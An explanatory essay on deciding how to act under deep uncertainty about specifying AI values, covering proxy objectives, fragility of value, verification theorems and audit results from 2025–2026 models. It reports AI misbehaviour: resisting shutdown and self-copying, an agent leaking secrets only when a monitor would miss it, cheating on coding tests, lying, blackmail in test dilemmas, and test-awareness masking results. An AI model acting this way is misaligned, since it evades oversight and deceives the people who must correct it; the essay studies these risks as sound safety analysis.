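# Deciding how to act when no one knows whether AI values can be specified safely

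## What has to be decided, and what is not known

Value specification means stating or teaching what an AI system should aim at. Developers do it with written rules, a reward signal (a number the system is trained to increase), examples, or feedback from people. If it succeeds, the system is aligned, meaning its goals and conduct match what its makers or users intend. No one has shown whether existing methods will achieve this for an AI much more capable than its makers, and companies are already working toward such systems.

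At the end of 2026, the strongest AI models work as agents that often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved famous open problems in mathematics. Bilge (2026) writes in *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI*, an article for the campaign group ControlAI, that in August OpenAI could no longer rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in one of its AIs, the most dangerous rating in its own framework. None of these systems is yet a superintelligence, meaning an AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost all intellectual work.

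### The broom and the cauldron

The usual small example comes from a cartoon. Soares (2017), in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, a talk given as head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), takes the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron, and supposes that Mickey had written a program instead. The program needs a score. Say it is 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is not. The program searches through the actions open to the broom, predicts the average score each would bring, and picks one that does well. For any action *a*,

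expected score of *a* = 1 × P(full | *a*) + 0 × P(not full | *a*) = P(full | *a*).

So the program works to raise the probability that the cauldron is full, which never quite reaches 1. There could be a leak, or "full" could mean slightly above the brim. Suppose the probability is 99.9% and another bucket would raise it to 99.95%. The bucket after that would raise it a little more. Water on the floor doesn't lower Mickey's score, because the score has no term for the floor.

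Mickey made two mistakes, and fixing one does not fix the other. He left out something he cared about, and he asked for a maximum, which turned a modest task into an open-ended one. Adding a term for the floor helps with the floor, but the objective still omits the stairs and anyone standing on them. Soares quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell on the general problem: if an objective depends on only *k* of the *n* quantities a system can affect, the best-scoring plan will often push the others to extremes, and one of those may matter a great deal to people.

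Developers first train a modern language model to predict text, then shape its behavior, usually by combining several methods. None of these involves writing a score like Mickey's by hand. With human feedback, raters compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and training adjusts the first model toward answers with high predicted ratings. With written principles, the company describes in a document how the model should behave, then trains it on answers that an AI has graded or revised using that document. Reinforcement learning on tasks is closer to Mickey's broom. The model attempts a problem, an automatic check grades the result (for instance, whether a program passes its tests), and training strengthens whatever led to a pass.

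Each method substitutes something measurable for what the makers want. A hurried rater may approve an answer that only looks right. A principle against "harm" depends on how the grading model interprets the word, and a program can pass its tests without doing what the customer needed. According to *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024), a statement by 25 scientists and policy scholars, the reward signal usually fails to capture the whole intended objective, and the training data never covers every situation the system will meet. The second problem concerns generalization, which is how behaviour learned in training carries over to new situations.

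Unlike the broom in the cauldron story, a present-day model asked to fill a cauldron knows that nobody wants a flood. This is an obvious objection to the story, but Soares had already distinguished what a system knows about human wishes from what it aims at. Much of the present dispute is about how far a system that learns what people want also comes to aim at it.

### Three questions inside the problem

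It helps to take the problem apart, because a method can do well on one piece and leave the others untouched.

Somebody has to choose which values an AI should aim at, but people can describe what they care about only roughly. AISafety.info's *AI's goals may not match ours* compares the job to writing a page on what makes a good car and forgetting to mention noise. Whoever chooses must also decide how ambitious to be. In a talk, Soares recommends starting with narrow tasks and leaving the whole of morality for later. But Soares did not know how to build a smarter-than-human system that would put a strawberry on a plate without any catastrophic side effect, even given an arbitrarily large computer. Another decision is whose values to use. A reader replying to AISafety.info imagines a superintelligence that takes the teachings of Jesus to heart, redistributes all wealth and dismantles every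 weapon. Such a system would be badly misaligned with what humanity actually does, but the reader is not sure that this counts against it.

Even if someone wrote out the right values in full, the developer would still have to get them into the system. Training rewards behaviour, and different goals can produce the same behaviour, so a model trained to act morally might instead have learned to act morally only when it could be caught misbehaving. Soares cites human evolution as a precedent. Natural selection favoured only the spreading of genes, yet humans care about love, food and fun, and they use birth control.

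Developers also need a way to check that an AI has the intended values. Engineers design a process that produces a modern AI through vast numbers of small automatic adjustments, rather than writing it line by line. The result is an enormous table of numbers. Anyone with access can read the numbers, but people understand little of what the patterns in them mean. For Soares, the most important part of the whole problem is being able to look inside an AI and confirm whether its targets match the ones its trainers selected for.

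Being able to check a system's values is especially important to someone who has to decide how to act. A laboratory with a dependable check could decline to deploy a system that failed, even if it had no idea how to instil values, while one with excellent training methods but no check might succeed completely and have no way to know. The word "alignment" tends to obscure this because its meaning varies. AISafety.info points out that, for present products, people mostly use it to mean controlling visible behaviour, such as whether a chatbot will utter a slur, and that companies mostly manage this. For systems whose work people can no longer check, the word also has to cover the values behind the behaviour.

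### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

"We don't know whether it is safe" can describe quite different situations. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight used "risk" for chances that people can measure and "uncertainty" for those they cannot. Bursting bottles are a risk for champagne makers, because a nearly constant share of them bursts and the loss becomes a fixed cost like labour or glass. Knight's example of uncertainty is a manufacturer deciding whether to expand the factory. The manufacturer calculates an estimate, and may even have a feeling about how good it is, but the case is so nearly unique that there is no record of similar cases from which to work out the odds.

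Knight's manufacturer knows roughly how a factory makes money, and he knows that money is his goal. Under deep uncertainty, decision-makers may not know even that much. Lempert, Popper and Bankes gave the standard definition in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a 2003 RAND study. Uncertainty is deep when analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, one or more of three things: the right model of how the main forces interact, the probabilities to put into that model, and how to value the possible outcomes. Their worked example was sustainable development over the coming century, where experts dispute both the mechanisms and the numbers, and the people affected want different things.

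Value specification for very capable AI meets all three parts of the definition. There is no agreed model of what training does to a system's goals. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, in *The Problem* (2025), which states MIRI's position, expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods. Evan Hubinger, in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), thinks "current models are quite well aligned" but expects the problem to get substantially harder. A commenter under that essay thinks alignment is on track to be solved at current levels of investment. They disagree despite having read much the same experiments. Without an agreed model, there is no agreed way to derive probabilities. Even people who agreed on the model and the probabilities could still disagree about how many years sooner medical advances would have to arrive to justify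 a given chance of catastrophe.

We can sort the possibilities into three cases. In the easy case, current methods suffice. In the middle case, they suffice only after much more work. In the hard case, no method will work in time. Bengio and colleagues say they do not know whether technical work can solve the fundamental problems in time, so they cannot exclude the hard case. People can still assign a probability to each case, but whether to rely on those probabilities is a dispute about decision rules, the procedures for choosing an option based on what people know.

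### The options and who holds them

A decision-maker can proceed, go ahead in stages, delay or halt. Proceeding means continuing to train and release more capable systems and repairing faults as they appear. Going ahead in stages means there is a real possibility of stopping at each one, so a company that has never worked out what would make it stop is simply proceeding. Delaying means waiting until a set date or until someone meets a stated condition. Halting means stopping with no planned restart.

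In practice, these options overlap. The "if-then" commitments that Bengio and colleagues ask companies to publish are a staged option, because a company takes a specified safety measure if a model shows a specified dangerous capability. In the same paper, they also want governments to be able to halt the development of exceptionally capable systems "until adequate protections are ready", which is a delay with a condition by the definitions above. But if no one knows whether the condition can ever be met, such a delay differs little from a halt. The position of Bensinger and colleagues is closest to a halt, since they call for a policy response aggressive enough to avert the catastrophe they expect.

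Laboratories, governments, researchers and the public have different options. A laboratory decides what to train, what to let its own staff use and what to release. Governments can license AI development, restrict how much autonomy AI has in important social roles, or order development to stop. Researchers choose which problems to work on and for whom. The public acts indirectly, through votes, purchases and pressure. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme risks from technology, reported that three-quarters of American adults wanted AI development to be strongly regulated, as pharmaceuticals are.

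Competition further limits the options. According to Bengio and colleagues, without breakthroughs in safety a developer must either risk building something unsafe or fall behind rivals who will take that risk. A laboratory that stops alone delays its own work but may not delay the technology by much. Only governments, probably several acting together, can therefore halt development entirely. Developers continue until those governments decide, so making no decision has the same effect as deciding to proceed.

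### No second attempt, and late evidence

The main reason to treat value specification differently from ordinary technology policy is that some possible mistakes could not be undone. If developers could count on noticing and correcting any mistake, it would be an ordinary policy question.

Soares compares a space probe with a phone app. The app's maker can release a fix when a bug turns up. Engineers can also fix a probe in flight, but only if the antenna, the receiver and the code that applies the fix still work. NASA has sometimes had three teams write the same software independently and let the three versions vote. An AI smarter than its operators would be like the probe, because they could correct it only while the part that accepts correction kept working. But unlike the probe, a capable enough AI pursuing almost any goal has an incentive to avoid being switched off, since it could not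 pursue that goal once it was off. Bengio and colleagues mention that it could copy itself across servers, as computer worms already do. They also describe how people could lose control without any resistance from AI, as companies and armies cut back on slow human checking to keep up with competitors, until AI systems fill roles that nobody can easily take back.

Many people reject the argument at this point because they doubt that AI will ever be that powerful. Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on giving AIs safe motivations*, separates the claim that superintelligent agents might become able to disempower humanity permanently from the claim that they might be motivated to do it. Someone can think the first claim silly and still ask how worrying the second would be if the first turned out true. This separation seems right, since value specification bears almost entirely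 on the second claim. Waiting also does permanent harm. If AI could help cure diseases, as Bengio and colleagues hope, some people will die of them during any delay.

Testing can help prevent a permanent mistake, but the situations that matter most can't be tested safely. Carlsmith's *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025) calls situations in which an AI could go rogue and succeed "dangerous inputs". A decision-maker most wants to know how a system behaves in these situations, but putting it in one means running the risk that the test was supposed to measure. A fake situation avoids that risk, but a capable system may notice the difference, so its behaviour there may not show what it would do in a real one. Safe behaviour therefore has to generalize "on the first safety-critical try", as Carlsmith says in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*.

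The alignment researcher Jan Leike says in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* that the field is still working "on easy mode" because the models are not really superhuman yet. That needs some qualification now that models have solved problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve. But a computer can check a proof, and no such checker exists for most of the work people would want to hand over to AI.

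The commenter who thinks alignment is on track rejects this whole picture, arguing that people can fail at alignment many times and learn from each failure. In this commenter's view, no single new model will gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, because new models need enormous capital, improve fairly slowly during training and have so far arrived in a smooth progression. The commenter adds that today's well-aligned models can monitor the next generation, which can then monitor the one after it. Another commenter answers that progress is smooth but exponential, so the gap between one model and the next keeps widening. A third asks what units progress is being measured in, since the same curve is a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

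The value of the staged option depends on the point at issue in that last exchange. If each generation is only slightly more capable than the one overseeing it, every step supplies evidence about the next, and a developer can stop in time. But if one step is too large for the overseers to follow, the good results from earlier steps will not cover it.

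## Why current theory does not show how to give AI the right values

The argument that present knowledge is inadequate rests on separate premises about choosing the values, instilling them and checking the result. A person can accept some of these premises without accepting the others. The online overview *Why ASI Alignment Is Hard* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) adds that the result will probably be a disaster if developers have not built exactly what they want.

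If roughly right values were good enough, specifying and teaching them would be an ordinary engineering problem, and developers would get closer with practice. The difficulty therefore depends largely on whether slightly wrong values are dangerous, and on whether anyone could tell them from exactly right ones.

### Writing down the target

Spizzirri argues in *The Specification Trap* (2026) that no fixed statement of human values can keep a very capable system aligned, whether the statement is a reward function, a written constitution or a learned model of what people prefer. The argument combines three old philosophical problems.

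David Hume observed that factual premises alone never entail a conclusion about what ought to be, and training data consist of facts. The record of a rater choosing answer A over answer B looks the same whether the rater chose out of deep conviction, on a whim, or because the question was confusing. Collecting more records of the same kind does not remove the ambiguity. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) lists a related mathematical result, that a person's behaviour does not determine their preferences, even for an observer who always favours the simpler explanation. Someone who loses at chess may be a weak player trying to win or a strong player trying to lose. To tell these apart, the observer needs an assumption about the player's skill, which the moves alone do not supply.

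Isaiah Berlin held that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. A utility function ranks every pair of outcomes by giving each outcome a number, but if Berlin was right, there is no correct ranking for it to match. A developer can avoid the single number by scoring each value separately and discarding only the options that another option beats on every value. The system must still choose among the remaining options, and each time it has to use a hidden weighting, pick arbitrarily or ask a person. Written principles have the same problem, because a system instructed to be helpful and harmless still has to decide what to do when the two conflict.

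Spizzirri's remaining problem extends what philosophers call the frame problem. A capable system changes the world people wrote its values for, and a word that had one clear meaning can become ambiguous. For example, when developers first train a system, being transparent means explaining its reasoning clearly. Later the system becomes able to produce clear, convincing explanations that do not match how it reached its answer. "Transparent" could then mean either clear or faithful to the system's actual reasoning, and the original training never separated the two because nobody had needed to.

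According to Spizzirri, the known remedies also interfere with each other. More data about behaviour, gathered to make up for Hume's gap, will contain more of the conflicts that Berlin described. Keeping several separate objectives works only while their meanings stay the same. Spizzirri acknowledges that this is not a proof, since someone might still find a fixed specification that avoids all three problems.

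The three problems do not seem equally serious for a decision about catastrophic risk. Hume's gap means that people have to supply the norm because data will not, but people do this all the time. A developer who forbids a model to help with nerve gas doesn't need to derive the rule from data. Pluralism is a severe problem for a system that has to settle every human conflict, but a milder one for a system that only has to leave people alive and able to run their own affairs, because those who put liberty first and those who put equality first can agree that extinction is terrible. Changing concepts are harder to set aside, because the most capable systems are also the ones likely to change the world most. Spizzirri makes a similar distinction, accepting fixed specifications for many bounded, closely monitored tools but not for autonomous systems at the frontier.

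Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, goes further and calls alignment ill-defined. One problem is that judging alignment by outcomes can change the verdict on an act long after it happens. Suppose an AI in 2000 had invented the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. It would have been aligned with its makers' intentions. If transformers later did grave harm, the same act would count as misaligned under a standard based on outcomes. People therefore have to specify the target beforehand, but Großmann points out that they disagree about it, their behaviour only partly reveals it, and it changes. Even a precise target may depend on facts that nobody knows yet. For example, an AI might help a drug company improve how two proteins bind, which is harmless until a new pathogen appears that relies on a closely related binding.

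The drug example, though, is about not knowing the consequences. Doctors and engineers face that too, and nobody concludes that their aims are ill-defined. Großmann's charge holds against "human values" as a target, but not against every target, and Großmann grants that people can state one for narrow tasks, such as restricting an agent to a list of approved actions.

### A procedure in place of a list

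People who cannot agree on a list of values might still agree on a way of choosing them. Großmann discusses a 2025 proposal in which Gabriel and Keeling accept that values conflict and want AI to follow principles produced by a fair process. Großmann finds this more plausible than a single correct value system, but objects that it only replaces the problem of choosing values with the problem of defining a fair process. Spizzirri raises much the same objection to philosophers who hold that rational procedures construct moral truth. Korsgaard, Scanlon and Habermas describe different procedures with different results, and data about behaviour cannot determine which procedure to use.

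Moving the problem still seems like progress. People who disagree about justice share courts and elections, and often accept a result they dislike because they accept how it was reached. But somebody has to set up the process, and not everyone affected can take part. *Acceptable Misalignment* by van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026), a paper on robots that keep learning, lists deciding who may legitimately set it up as one of four obstacles to full alignment. A fair process would also give its result in words, which developers would still have to turn into a machine's goals.

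Spizzirri's own answer is to keep the specification open. Spizzirri argues that a specification becomes a trap when it stops changing in response to whatever it governs. Regular retraining doesn't solve this, because the system pursues a fixed target between updates, and each update only replaces that target with a newer one. Spizzirri wants a system whose values, including the concepts it uses to frame them, form and change through its continuing dealings with people. Nobody has built such a system, and Spizzirri leaves open whether anyone can.

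An open specification works only if the AI lets people revise its values, and the proposal does not yet show how to ensure this. Bensinger and colleagues argue that a strongly goal-directed AI would treat a change of goal as an obstacle, since the new goal will usually score badly by the standard of the old one. Researchers would therefore have to solve part of the alignment problem before an open specification could help with the rest.

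Großmann describes a "performative target shift", in which an AI changes the preferences by which people later judge it. Widespread use might, for example, make people more willing to let AI act on its own. In a case from Spizzirri, an assistant learns to ask for consent, then becomes so trusted a companion that users approve things they would otherwise have refused. A specification that is updated to match what people want would also incorporate these changes. To distinguish learning from manipulation, the designers would need a standard that does not itself change, which is the kind of fixed specification they were trying to avoid.

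### What training selects for

Eliezer Yudkowsky and his colleagues at MIRI have long argued that even if people agreed on a target, developers would not know how to make an AI pursue it. Bensinger and colleagues call picking the right goal outer alignment and getting any particular goal into the system inner alignment, and they consider inner alignment the more basic problem. They think stories about badly worded wishes overstate what developers can do, because developers cannot yet give an AI any particular goal, even a badly worded one.

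Bensinger and colleagues point out that training rewards behaviour, which many different goals could produce. They add that training tends to reach simple, workable solutions first and build on them, so they expect it to produce goals that merely correlated with reward during training. Like Soares, they cite human evolution, in which sweet and fatty flavours were a good guide to nutrition until people learned to make junk food.

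The premise that the first critical attempt must succeed holds only if the decisive faults appear late and nobody can correct them once they do. Bensinger and colleagues expect the faults to appear late because they think many of the problems that matter for superintelligence don't show up in weaker systems that are safe to experiment on.

The weakest step comes earlier, between "behaviour does not determine goals" and "training will very likely produce the wrong goals". Many goals fit the training data, but this shows only that training could produce a wrong one. To call that likely, one has to know which of the fitting goals training favours. Human evolution is a single precedent, and it differs from AI training in an important way. Natural selection worked on animals that had no concept of genetic fitness, so it could hardly make them want it. A language model has already learned from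 an enormous amount of human writing about harm and fairness before anyone trains its conduct, so roughly the right concepts are there for training to use. Bensinger and colleagues answer that a system can pass an ethics test without caring about ethics. That is true, but it again shows only that a wrong goal is possible.

Baum, Binkytė and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught*, reach a related conclusion without assuming that training creates hidden goals. They start from the difference between a norm and a price. A person who respects a confidence doesn't weigh what they could gain by breaking it. Closing a deal, for example, is no reason to tell. A reward signal can only attach a penalty to telling, which a large enough gain can outweigh, and training applies the penalty only when a monitor or reviewer notices the violation.

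One example is an agent that negotiates by email and must never disclose private messages. Suppose, using invented numbers, that in 100 training episodes the agent can close a deal only by leaking a message. The monitor would notice the leak in 20 of them and miss it in the other 80. The agent earns 1 point for closing a deal and loses 50 for a noticed leak.

- An agent that never leaks earns 0.
- An agent that can tell when the monitor would miss a leak, and leaks only then, earns 80.

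Raising the fine from 50 to 5,000 makes no difference, because the second agent is never fined. Better monitoring would reduce the 80. Developers could also give 1 point for an honest report that the deal cannot be closed properly. Both agents would then earn 100, so training would favour neither the leaky agent nor the honest one. Baum and colleagues call the strength of the reward for finishing a task "goal pressure", and expect that lowering it would make violations rarer but not rule them out.

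A written constitution can tell the model not to leak, but Baum and colleagues regard it as one more input. Training shapes how the model acts on the text, and a model that takes the text as binding will look the same, whenever anyone is watching, as one that follows it only when doing so benefits it.

The argument covers only what training rewards. Something like a real constraint might still form inside the network, and the training records would not show it. The price analogy also doesn't cover training on worked examples, which involves no penalties. Still, both kinds of agent behave well under observation, so a developer cannot tell from observed good behavior alone which kind training has produced.

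### When a near miss is dangerous

In 2009, Yudkowsky coined the term "fragility of value" for the idea that a slightly wrong version of human values, pursued hard enough, leads to a worthless world. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) formalize this idea in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. In their simplest model, the world has a finite number *N* of possible states. People give each state a value *f* between 0 and 1, and the trained agent gives each a value *g* on the same scale. The developers cannot make *g* equal to *f*, but they can guarantee that the two differ on at most a share *β* of the states. The agent then pushes the world toward states with high *g*. The agent's values count as catastrophic if the average human value of the outcome always falls to that of the worst state as the agent's power to optimize grows without limit.

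Assume that *f* is not the same everywhere and that people consider no state perfect, so *f* is always below 1. Cross and colleagues prove that a catastrophic *g* can then pass the developers' test exactly when

*β* ≥ 1/*N*.

The proof assigns the value 1 in *g* to the state that people like least and leaves every other value unchanged. The agent then disagrees with people about only one state out of *N*, but it heads for that state. If *β* is below 1/*N*, the test allows no disagreement, so only a perfect copy of human values passes.

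In their example an agent controls two railway switches as two trains approach a junction. If both trains turn, they crash.

| Outcome | Human value | Agent's value |
|---|---|---|
| Both go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The agent has three of the four values right. Under one of the paper's rules for optimization, the probability of each state is proportional to its starting probability times *e*^(*kg*), where *k* is the agent's optimizing power. If all four outcomes start out equally likely, the average human value is 0.5 at *k* = 0. At *k* = 10, the crash is about 70% likely and the average has fallen to 0.26. At *k* = 50, the crash is more than 99% likely and the average is below 0.01. More switches make the test harder to meet. Twenty switches have over a million settings, so a guarantee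 of agreement on 99.9999% of them would still allow one fatal error.

In another model, an agent that cares about everything people care about can still be dangerous because it trades those things off at different rates than people do. A restaurant agent that values both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, for example, may sacrifice satisfaction completely to serve more meals. Berlin's point about weighing values therefore matters in practice. In the finite model, however, the more states people regard as perfect, the more an agent can disagree with them without being catastrophic, because a catastrophic agent would have to be wrong about every one of those states.

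Cross and colleagues say they have shown only that such agents exist, not how often training would produce one. Estimating that would require a probability distribution over the goals that training yields. In a version of the model with continuous states, the proof adds a thin spike of value at the worst point, and they concede that this function is "not particularly natural". The developers' test is also odd because it treats every disagreement alike, whereas a railway engineer would check the crash first. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human–AI Alignment*, uses a different formal model, in which limited samples systematically miss rare, high-loss states, and similarly concludes that oversight should concentrate on safety-critical parts of the task space instead of covering everything evenly. Those parts are obvious in the example with two switches, but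 developers might not recognize the dangerous states in advance in a world that a superintelligence is rearranging.

The theorem concerns agents that optimize without limit. A high rate of agreement, averaged over all states, offers no protection against such an agent. Cross and colleagues suggest designs such as quantilizers, which choose from a top fraction of the available actions instead of always taking the best one. The model does not settle whether near misses are usually fatal.

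### What no general checker can do

Rice's theorem (1953) rules out one kind of dependable check on finished systems. It shows that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether what the program computes has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. The theorem does not cover properties of how a program is written.

No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it will ever issue some forbidden command. A checker that could do this could also determine whether any program ever finishes, which Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do. To test a program P, one would write a new program that runs P in isolation and issues the command if P finishes. The new program is safe exactly when P runs forever, so checking its safety would settle whether P finishes. Alignment is the same sort of property if it means good conduct on every possible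 input. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) adopts the convention that a single violation on any input makes a system unaligned.

Real computers are finite, which weakens the argument considerably. Agarwal (2026) notes in *No Certificate for Alignment* that Rice's theorem does not strictly apply to deployed language models, because they have a fixed context window and limited numerical precision. In principle, one could check such a model by trying every possible input, but checking may take too long. Großmann's survey includes a 2017 proof that verifying even simple properties of a common kind of neural network is NP-complete. No one has found a method that solves every case of such a problem quickly, and most computer scientists think none exists. The survey also cites a 2026 result that puts verification of one simplified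 type of transformer in a much harder class, where even the memory required can grow exponentially.

Agarwal combines these limits into a trilemma, arguing that no verifier can be sound, complete and tractable at once when alignment covers an open-ended range of inputs. A sound verifier never certifies a misaligned system, a complete verifier never rejects an aligned one, and a tractable verifier's running time grows only moderately with the size of the system.

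The argument can be illustrated with a toy system that takes a number between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if the number is above a threshold *θ*, and 0 otherwise. It counts as aligned if it outputs 1 for at least 95% of the range, which means *θ* must be 0.05 or less. A system with *θ* = 0.04 is aligned and one with *θ* = 0.06 is not, but they differ only on inputs between 0.04 and 0.06. A verifier that tries 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9 gets identical answers from both, so it must either certify the misaligned system or reject the aligned one. For any finite set of tests, some aligned system and some misaligned system will give the same answers.

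The example has a gap, because anyone who can read *θ* can settle the matter without running a test. Agarwal's proof of this part assumes that the verifier can only query the network for outputs, but developers can inspect the whole network. Agarwal's experiment demonstrates the difference. It uses a tiny network trained to give an output of at least 0.5 throughout a square region of inputs, and checks it with a method that tracks the range of possible values through each layer. The method proved the property for a box covering 49% of the region, which contains infinitely many inputs, but was inconclusive for the larger boxes. The argument from finite testing is therefore strong against testing behaviour from outside. It does not apply to methods that inspect the network's internals, though they still face the problem of computing time.

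Developers might instead watch a system while it runs, but Großmann cites two results that limit this approach. In 2021, Alfonseca and colleagues showed that for sufficiently expressive systems, no algorithm can always decide whether an action will cause harm. In 2026, Ball and colleagues constructed language models for which no efficient filter can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones.

### Why a worst-case theorem leaves room for success

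Geometry has a helpful precedent in the proof that no procedure with compass and unmarked straightedge can divide every angle into three equal parts. Those tools can still trisect some angles, such as a right angle, and a ruler with two marks on it is enough to trisect any angle. The impossibility is real, but it applies only to methods that must work for every angle using just a compass and unmarked straightedge.

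The same two ways around the problem exist for verification. Rice's theorem rules out a checker that works on all programs, including ones written to defeat it, but programmers can still prove particular programs correct. For example, they can prove that a sorting routine will put any list in order because they wrote it in a form that makes the proof possible. A developer needs to verify only one system, and may choose to build one that is easy to verify. Worst-case hardness also doesn't show that typical cases are hard. According to Agarwal, exact solvers with exponential worst-case running times are practical for moderate-sized components such as embedded controllers.

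It also helps to aim for something weaker or narrower. Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude from their survey that the theorems rule out 100% guarantees of safety, but that much remains possible if probabilities are accepted instead. They also found that some of the theorems are too specific, or rest on hidden assumptions that limit their use. Nayebi's paper presents both barriers to alignment and explicit algorithms for the cases in which it is achievable. A companion post, *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees*, addresses corrigibility, which means that an AI lets people correct it or shut it down. This is a narrower target than the whole of human values.

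Großmann accepts that worst-case analysis does not rule out success in restricted settings, but replies that a general guarantee has to cover the worst case. That seems fair, and there are two more reasons for caution. First, current training methods search for a network that scores well, not one that suits proof, and the result may be far outside the class that anyone can verify. Second, a proof needs a formal statement of what to prove. Großmann makes this point about Guaranteed Safe AI, a programme that combines a formal safety specification, a mathematical model of the world and a verifier. Its guarantees hold only if the specification and the world model are good enough, so the difficulty of writing down the target remains.

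Approximate success can still produce many failures at scale. For example, a system with a hypothetical failure rate of one in a million would fail about a thousand times in a billion uses. Whether that is tolerable depends on whether each failure stays small, and Großmann worries about systems that could copy themselves or spread an error to others.

Some writers claim much more than the theorems support. In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) argues that alignment rests on a logical contradiction. According to Yao, people use machine learning because they cannot list all the safety rules, but making it safe requires examples that only such a list could generate. Yet nobody can list the rules for recognizing a cat, and people still supply pictures from which a network learns to recognize cats it has never seen. Learning safety this way may fail, but the cause would be how the system generalizes,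 not a logical contradiction. Yao also argues that safe policies have "measure zero", meaning that a policy picked at random from the whole space would have no chance of being safe. But training doesn't pick policies at random, so this doesn't show that it can't find a safe one. People easily find whole numbers, which also have measure zero among all numbers, because they don't pick at random either.

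### Unproved and impossible

The theory so far supports the claim that no one knows how to align a superintelligence, but not the stronger claim that no one could. The stronger claim would require a proof that no design or training process could ever produce a superintelligence with the intended values, and none of these theorems proves that. Cross and colleagues prove that a weak test can let a bad agent through, and the verification results concern what people can confirm about a system they already have. An aligned system might exist, and a developer might even have built it, without anyone being able to certify that it is aligned.

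The headline claims are weaker when read this way. Großmann uses "not solvable" to mean that no general guarantee holds across open-ended conditions, and he expressly allows that narrow objectives are achievable. Van Lier and colleagues call full alignment impossible in theory and in practice, but they compare the task to building a playground, where children will sometimes fall and the designer's job is to make falls rare and minor. That comparison suits a household robot better than a system whose first serious fault might be beyond repair, though "not perfectly aligned" describes both.

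MIRI's position also depends on what people know and how soon they could learn more. Bensinger and colleagues expect that AI can in principle be built without the defects they describe, though they call this a long-term hope. Their demand that governments stop development therefore depends on a forecast that the field will not learn how to do this in time, and new evidence could change that forecast. A proof of impossibility would establish the hard case, in which no method works in time, but no such proof exists. The easy case has no better theoretical support, because nobody has derived from current training methods that a superintelligence would end up with the values its developers intended.

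## What tests and deployed models show about current methods

Theory does not settle whether AI values can be specified safely, so a decision-maker has to look at how existing models behave. Most of the evidence comes from staged tests and training experiments. In 2026, AI agents also broke into real computer systems during several tests of their hacking skill, which showed how they behave in situations nobody had planned.

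### One model probes another

Jan Leike leads alignment science at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike calls automated auditing the best measure of alignment so far, though a "very imperfect" one. A researcher gives an auditing model a scenario to explore. The model under test might be a shopping assistant on the dark web, or it might face imminent shutdown unless people come to harm. The auditor tries to get it to misbehave, and a third model judges the transcript. Since no person has to write or grade each exchange, a laboratory can test every new model in many scenarios and compare the results.

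By this measure, models improved a great deal during 2025. Leike had been nervous early that year because models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning were behaving badly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on coding tests, OpenAI's o3 often lied, and early versions of Claude Opus 4 showed record levels of deception, most of which Anthropic removed before release. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released on 29 September, did much better in audits than Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, both released on 22 May. Opus 4.5, released on 24 November, did better still, and Leike rates OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as its equal.

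Developers kept adding reinforcement learning through 2025, and the misbehaviour that audits can detect went down. This counts against some researchers' fear that more reinforcement learning would produce models that pursue goals of their own and hide them.

Single test scores need more careful interpretation. Leike reports that "agentic misalignment", in which a model working as an agent does something like blackmail to protect its goal, fell to essentially zero with Sonnet 4.5. But in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda explains that Sonnet 4.5 had become much better at noticing when it was being tested. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) discloses that Anthropic had also trained it on scenarios built like the test. In situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5.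 Sonnet 4.5's score is therefore weak evidence of how it would act outside the test.

The result for Opus 4.5 is stronger. Anthropic did not train the model on those scenarios, and it removed a dataset that had been making the model suspicious of tests. If suspicion had been hiding bad behaviour, removing the dataset should have exposed more of it. Instead, the finished model was less suspicious and less misaligned, so Leike guesses that test awareness explains only a small part of the progress, at least for Anthropic's models. Other parts of the training also changed, so this was not a controlled experiment.

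Anthropic has since added 70 scenarios to Petri, its auditing tool, and made them harder to recognize as tests. It also trained models to sabotage the company overtly, and found that its pre-release audits could catch them. But overt saboteurs should be the easiest for an audit to catch, and decision-makers have more to fear from a model that behaves well until it has a real chance to sabotage.

### Teaching reasons and teaching answers

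Kutasov and colleagues studied which kinds of training carry over to situations not covered in training. Their main test used fictional dilemmas in which Claude could reach an assigned goal by blackmail, by sabotaging research or by framing someone for a crime. In one, Claude reads in company emails that an employee called Kyle is about to wipe it and is having an affair. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option 22% of the time, averaged across the three kinds of dilemma.

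The researchers then trained copies of Sonnet 4 on different sets of example conversations. The amounts are in tokens, the word fragments a model reads.

| What the examples contain | Amount | Unethical choices afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No extra examples | none | 22% |
| Claude avoids the unethical option in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with answers that also reason about ethics | about 30 million | about 3% |
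| A larger set of those reasoned answers | 85 million | about 1% |
| Claude advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

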